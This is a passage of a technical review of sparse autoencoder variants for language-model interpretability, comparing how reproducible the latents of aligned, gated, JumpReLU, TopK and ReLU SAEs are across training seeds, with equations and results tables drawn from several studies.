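Suppose an SAE has one latent and no biases and must reconstruct a single input $x$ exactly, so that $x=(e\cdot x)\,d$. Then $x$ is a multiple of $d$, and substituting $x=\alpha d$ gives $e\cdot d=1$, which suggests that the score should be 1. In trained SAEs for three language models, Brzozowski and Chung found two groups of latents, one with scores near 1 and one near 0. In an SAE trained on Pythia, latents with higher scores were more likely to have a close match in a larger SAE (a correlation of 0.65) and somewhat easier to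 interpret (0.32).

Aligned training fixes the score at 1 for every latent. The SAE learns a free vector $a$ for each latent and computes the encoder direction from it:

$$e=a+\frac{1-a\cdot d}{\|d\|^2}\,d.$$

For example, if $d=(2,0)$ and $a=(0.1,0.7)$, then $a\cdot d=0.2$, the fraction is $0.8/4=0.2$, and $e=(0.5,0.7)$, so $e\cdot d=1$. The method adds no settings to tune.

In the round trip, aligned training sets the diagonal of $M=WA$ to 1 and leaves the other entries free. An SAE can meet this part of the requirement with any number of latents. A latent active alone then returns the correct strength, apart from the biases, but latents that are active together still interfere.

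Brzozowski and Chung compared runs from different seeds on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents. Aligned training raised agreement for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. For TopK with $k=20$, the advantage appeared early and grew during training. They plot these results without giving values, so it is unclear which type gained more.

They attribute the gain to removing a degree of freedom that lets different seeds settle on different but equally good dictionaries. That can explain only part of the gain, because the constraint removes just one of each latent's 2,304 encoder weights on Gemma.

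Dead latents may explain more of the gain in agreement from aligned training. Aligned training reduced the share of dead latents in the 4,096-latent ReLU SAEs from 20% to almost none, and it also reduced dead latents in the TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents. The agreement score was a nearest-neighbor average over the whole dictionary, so fewer dead latents would raise it even if the live latents agreed no better than before.

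The SAEs also trained on only about 760 tokens per latent, so part of the gain from aligned training may be an improvement that ordinary SAEs would reach with more training. Brzozowski and Chung repeated their reconstruction and dead-latent tests with 500 million tokens, but did not repeat the comparison between seeds.

A stricter constraint is weight tying, which makes each encoder direction equal to its decoder direction. In tests on Pythia and Gemma, it also reduced dead latents but made reconstruction worse. An encoder direction that differs from its decoder direction can partly cancel interference from other latents, and weight tying prevents this.

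## Whether JumpReLU and gated autoencoders behave like TopK or like ReLU

ReLU and TopK SAEs differ in their sparsity penalty, in their limit on active latents, and in whether the output jumps when one latent displaces another. Any of these differences could affect agreement between seeds. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs combine these properties differently, so their agreement scores can help show which differences matter.

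### Two ways to train the same encoder

In 2024, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published gated SAEs and, a few months later, JumpReLU SAEs. They designed both to keep weak latents at zero without shrinking the strong ones.

A gated SAE computes two numbers for each latent from one encoder direction $w$. Leaving out the decoder bias, they are

$$g=w\cdot x+b_g,\qquad m=e^{r}(w\cdot x)+b_m.$$

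The first number is the gate. If $g$ is positive, the latent outputs its strength $m$, or zero if $m$ is negative. If $g$ is not positive, the latent outputs zero. The loss has three terms:

$$L=\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_i\max(g_i,0)+\|x-\hat{x}_g\|_2^2.$$

The L1 penalty in the second term applies to the gate values, not to the strengths. In the third term, $\hat{x}_g$ is a second reconstruction that uses the positive gate values instead of the strengths, along with a frozen copy of the decoder. Without this term, only the penalty would affect the gates, and training would close all of them.

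A JumpReLU SAE has one raw value $s$ and one threshold $\theta$ per latent. Its original loss penalizes the number of active latents:

$$L=\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\,\|z\|_0.$$

When a latent overlaps with no other, activating it at its raw value $s$ lowers the squared error by $s^2$ and adds $\lambda$ to the sparsity penalty, so the best threshold is $\sqrt{\lambda}$. With $\lambda=1$, a raw value of 1.2 stays at 1.2 and a raw value of 0.9 becomes zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues approximate a gradient for the count of active latents, which adjusts the threshold using inputs whose raw value falls in a narrow window around it. A latent whose raw values all lie well below its threshold gets no updates from this loss, so JumpReLU latents can die too.

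Gated and JumpReLU encoders can compute the same function. A gate is open when $w\cdot x>-b_g$, or equivalently when $m>b_m-e^{r}b_g$. If the right-hand side of the second inequality is not negative, it acts as a JumpReLU threshold on $m$. Any consistent difference between the two in agreement across seeds must therefore come from training.

### What a penalty on the gate can do

If shrinkage lowers agreement across seeds, gated SAEs should reproduce better than ReLU SAEs, and should score close to TopK in studies where TopK leads. If the L1 penalty raises agreement by favoring some dictionaries over others, gated SAEs might instead resemble ReLU SAEs, since they also have an L1 penalty. But that penalty never acts directly on the decoder, so it can't influence the dictionary in the same way.

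Suppose an input has length 10 along a direction $v$, and two latents point 30 degrees to either side of $v$. With $\lambda=2$, a ReLU SAE activates each latent at 5.11, which is 0.67 too low. The remaining error points along $v$ and turns both latents toward it. A gated SAE also has gate values of 5.11, but it sets activation strengths separately, so they can take the exact value of 5.77. The reconstruction is then perfect, so no error remains to turn the decoder directions. Two latents at 20 degrees would reconstruct the input equally well, so the angle can depend on the seed.

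The gate penalty can still rule out some tilted dictionaries by closing gates. In the earlier example with two perpendicular true directions, the tilted dictionary used a strong latent and a weak one for an input that lay on a single true direction. A well-trained gate would turn off the weak latent, and training to reduce the resulting reconstruction error would rotate the strong latent back toward the true direction. A gated SAE therefore keeps the part of the L1 penalty that selects latents but loses the part that acts on their strengths.

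### Gated SAEs in three studies

Song and colleagues trained both JumpReLU and gated autoencoders in their sweep. The table shows the best PW-MCC for each and where it falls on a scale from the ReLU score (0%) to the TopK score (100%).

| SAE type | Pythia-160M | Position | Gemma-2-2B | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | 0.737 | 76% | 0.703 | 60% |
| JumpReLU | 0.495 | 6% | 0.741 | 77% |

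The gated SAEs scored closer to TopK on both models, as the shrinkage explanation predicts. They scored best at penalties of 0.06 on Pythia and 0.04 on Gemma, both inside the range tested, so a wider sweep probably would not have raised their scores. Song and colleagues conclude that SAE types with direct control over L0 consistently beat types with an L1 penalty, but their own gated SAEs, which use an L1 penalty, beat Matryoshka BatchTopK on both models and JumpReLU on Pythia.

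Dead latents could also explain why the gated SAEs reproduced better than the ReLU SAEs, since the gated SAEs on Pythia had fewer of them. Assuming the gated SAEs had none and dead ReLU latents matched at chance level, 44% of the ReLU latents on Pythia, or 21% on Gemma, would have to be dead to explain the whole gap. Brzozowski and Chung found about 20% dead in narrower ReLU SAEs, so dead latents could explain the whole gap on Gemma, but probably not on Pythia.

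On GPT-2, by contrast, Paulo and Belrose found that both gated and ReLU SAEs reproduced better than TopK SAEs. This fits the idea that the penalty makes training more consistent, though their plot doesn't clearly show whether gated SAEs reproduced as well as ReLU SAEs.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* provides the most data, with both JumpReLU and gated SAEs trained on eight models. Its gated SAEs use the original gated loss, with the penalty tuned toward an L0 of 64. For its JumpReLU SAEs, the researchers set the thresholds from the data and recalibrated them periodically, instead of learning them as in the original. The table gives the share of latents with a match in another seed, and the gap in percentage points to TopK and ReLU.

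| Model | Gated | Gap to TopK | Gap to ReLU | JumpReLU | Gap to TopK | Gap to ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 41.1% | −5.5 | −36.9 | 42.8% | −3.8 | −35.2 |
| Pythia-160M | 46.4% | −2.6 | −31.7 | 44.7% | −4.3 | −33.4 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 58.5% | −4.4 | −25.4 | 62.3% | −0.6 | −21.6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 60.9% | −1.3 | −23.6 | 64.5% | +2.3 | −20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7% | +2.8 | −11.3 | 67.8% | +1.9 | −12.2 |
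| Qwen-2.5-7B | 27.8% | −18.6 | −41.4 | 56.3% | +9.9 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 57.2% | −0.8 | −14.1 | 61.2% | +3.2 | −10.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.3% | −2.0 | −16.1 | 61.0% | +2.7 | −11.4 |

Gated SAEs score within 6 points of TopK on every model except Qwen, where one of the three gated runs failed to train properly. They score at least 11 points below ReLU on every model. So they behave like TopK, as in the study by Song and colleagues, but here TopK is less reproducible than ReLU. Removing shrinkage was associated with lower agreement. The scores exclude dead and rarely active latents, so dead latents cannot explain the result.

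The gated results from Paulo and Belrose and from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* conflict on GPT-2, possibly in part because massive activations create a dominant direction. When the second study removed that direction from the training data, gated SAEs overtook TopK on GPT-2, with 51.5% of latents shared against 44.3%, but ReLU was still far ahead at 82.4%. The studies also count shared latents differently, since Paulo and Belrose require the encoder directions to match as well.

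### Adding a penalty on the strengths

In the same study, the researchers tested whether the missing penalty on strengths matters by adding a second L1 penalty, with weight $\beta$, to the final activations of gated SAEs on GPT-2. In two other versions, they let this penalty train only some of the weights. The table includes the 50 most important latents, and its last column gives the share of variance that the SAE misses outside the dominant direction.

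| $\beta$ | Weights that the extra penalty trains | Top 50 shared | Dictionary shared | L0 | Variance missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 11.0% | 41.1% | 56.8 | 15.7% |
| 0.1 | all | 92.0% | 50.7% | 55.1 | 14.7% |
| 0.1 | only the scale and bias of the strengths | 89.0% | 49.7% | 54.9 | 14.7% |
| 0.1 | only the shared encoder | 10.0% | 47.8% | 55.0 | 14.8% |
| 0.3 | all | 98.0% | 54.7% | 59.9 | 14.6% |
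| 1.0 | all | 93.0% | 63.7% | 65.2 | 14.6% |

The extra penalty raised agreement without making reconstruction worse. For the 50 most important latents, almost all of the gain came from penalizing the strengths. This is what we would expect from the example of two latents on either side of $v$, because most of these 50 latents share the dominant direction between them. Across the whole dictionary, penalizing the strengths and penalizing the encoder helped by similar amounts.

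The shared part of the dictionary grew by more than half, even though a penalty on strengths also brings back some shrinkage. If shrinkage were the main cause of low agreement, the scores should have fallen. Even at $\beta=1$, the shared part was still 14 points smaller than in the ReLU SAEs, which were sparser.

The gate penalty sometimes stabilizes the important latents by itself. Of the top 50 gated latents, 87% reappeared in other seeds on Pythia-160M and 99% on Llama-3.1-8B. On Pythia-6.9B, raising the gate penalty's weight from 7 to 8 increased that share from 15% to 77%, while the share for the whole dictionary fell from 60.9% to 56.1%. How well a gated SAE's most important latents reproduce can therefore depend heavily on a small change in this weight.

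A version of the experiment with TopK SAEs comes closer to isolating the penalty. The researchers kept $k=64$ and added $\beta\|z\|_1$ to the loss. These are the results for two seeds on Pythia-1.4B:

| $\beta$ | Dictionary shared | L0 | Variance missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% | 64.0 | 22.8% |
| 0.3 | 71.8% | 62.6 | 22.8% |
| 1 | 79.4% | 62.3 | 23.4% |
| 3 | 87.6% | 49.7 | 27.3% |

At $\beta=1$, the penalty raised agreement by 17 points and barely changed L0 or reconstruction. This closed most of the gap to the ReLU SAEs on this model, which had 83.9% agreement. On GPT-2, with five seeds, $\beta=0.3$ raised agreement from 45.8% to 57.3% at almost the same L0 and reconstruction quality, but the remaining gap to ReLU was much larger than on the first model.

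This result also bears on two explanations that do not involve the penalty. The first is that TopK's discontinuity makes training less consistent. Gated and JumpReLU outputs also jump when a latent switches on, and their low scores in the eight-model comparison fit that explanation. But a TopK SAE with an added L1 penalty has the same jumps, and it scored close to ReLU on Pythia-1.4B. The second explanation, from Gerasimov and colleagues, is the fixed limit on active latents. Gated SAEs scored like TopK, though, and they have no such limit.

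The penalty is easy to set too high. In a separate GPT-2 experiment with ten initializations and clipped gradients, the TopK SAEs with $\beta=0.3$ collapsed to a median of 53 live latents out of 3,072.

### JumpReLU and its dead latents

Without a penalty on activation strengths, a JumpReLU SAE should behave like TopK, and more specifically like BatchTopK, which also applies a threshold in use, though a single one for the whole dictionary. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* supports this, since its scores for JumpReLU and BatchTopK differ by less than 3 points on every model. However, its JumpReLU uses recalibrated thresholds, which make it closer to BatchTopK than the original design is. The researchers also trained JumpReLU SAEs with learned thresholds on two models, but they report sparsity and reconstruction for those, not agreement between seeds.

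In Song and colleagues' study, JumpReLU tied with BatchTopK on Gemma but scored barely above ReLU on Pythia. Its score was 0.246 higher on Gemma than on Pythia, while no other type of autoencoder changed by more than 0.1 between the models. They used a version of JumpReLU with a target L0, and a target of 40 was best on both models.

The Pythia score of 0.495 may reflect dead latents more than the JumpReLU design, since the JumpReLU SAEs on Pythia, like the ReLU ones, had many of them. If the live JumpReLU latents on Pythia agreed as well as the whole dictionary did on Gemma, a dead share of about 41% would produce that score. Song and colleagues do not report the actual share for either model. Their plot of similarity against activation frequency also shows two separate clusters of JumpReLU latents, which they take as a possible sign that training treats two groups of latents differently.

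This makes the Pythia result a poor test of the explanations. A JumpReLU SAE without shrinkage scored almost as low as ReLU, which would suggest that shrinkage isn't the cause of ReLU's low score. But if many latents were dead, the result shows only that two types with many dead latents both score badly. The sweep also varied only sparsity, not the settings specific to JumpReLU, such as the width of the window around the threshold. A poor choice of these settings could have hurt JumpReLU on one model and not on the other.

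Gerasimov and colleagues' JumpReLU SAEs on GPT-2 probably had few dead latents, since at most 5% of the latents were unstable.

| JumpReLU L0 | EV | Stable latents | Unstable latents | Stable share, unstable latents removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0.841 | 62.4% | 4.9% | 65.6% |
| 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% | 64.2% |
| 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% | 62.6% |

At an L0 of about 60, JumpReLU's stable share is 10 points above TopK's and 19 points below ReLU's. It stays between them at every similarity cutoff the researchers tried. JumpReLU's stable share is also 10 points above TopK's at an EV of 0.902, and 6 points above at an EV of about 0.88. The lead disappears among the sparsest SAEs. The JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 29 has nearly the same stable share as the TopK SAE with $k=32$, but its EV is 0.021 lower.

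TopK's stable share fell by 12 points as $k$ rose from 32 to 80, while JumpReLU's fell by only 2 points over a wider range. Much of this difference comes from latents that almost never reappear, which became more common in TopK SAEs as $k$ rose but not in JumpReLU SAEs. Removing unstable latents from both types reduces JumpReLU's lead from 10 points to 6 at an EV of 0.902, and from 6 points to 3 at about 0.88. Over a third of JumpReLU's latents reappear in some seeds but not in others, about the same share as for TopK and nearly twice the share for ReLU.

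It is unclear whether JumpReLU was trained with an L1 or an L0 penalty. Gerasimov and colleagues describe it as their ReLU SAE, which has an L1 penalty, with a learned threshold added. They do not mention an L0 penalty, although they cite the original paper, which uses one. JumpReLU seems to have little shrinkage, since with about 60 active latents its EV is 0.884, compared with 0.833 for ReLU. An L0 penalty would explain this, but so would a weak L1 penalty, which could be enough to reach the same L0 because the threshold already removes many weak activations. An L1 penalty could be what makes JumpReLU more stable than TopK. If the penalty was L0, the extra stability must come from something else, such as being able to use more latents on some inputs than on others. But BatchTopK can largely do that too, and it was no more stable than TopK in the same experiment.

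Other comparisons provide little evidence about JumpReLU or gated SAEs. Choi and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of ReLU and TopK, but none of their 36 settings included either design. Paulo and Belrose trained no JumpReLU SAEs, but they cite a benchmark in which JumpReLU and TopK latents split more often than ReLU latents, meaning that several narrow latents replaced a general one. They consider this consistent with their own finding that ReLU SAEs are more stable.
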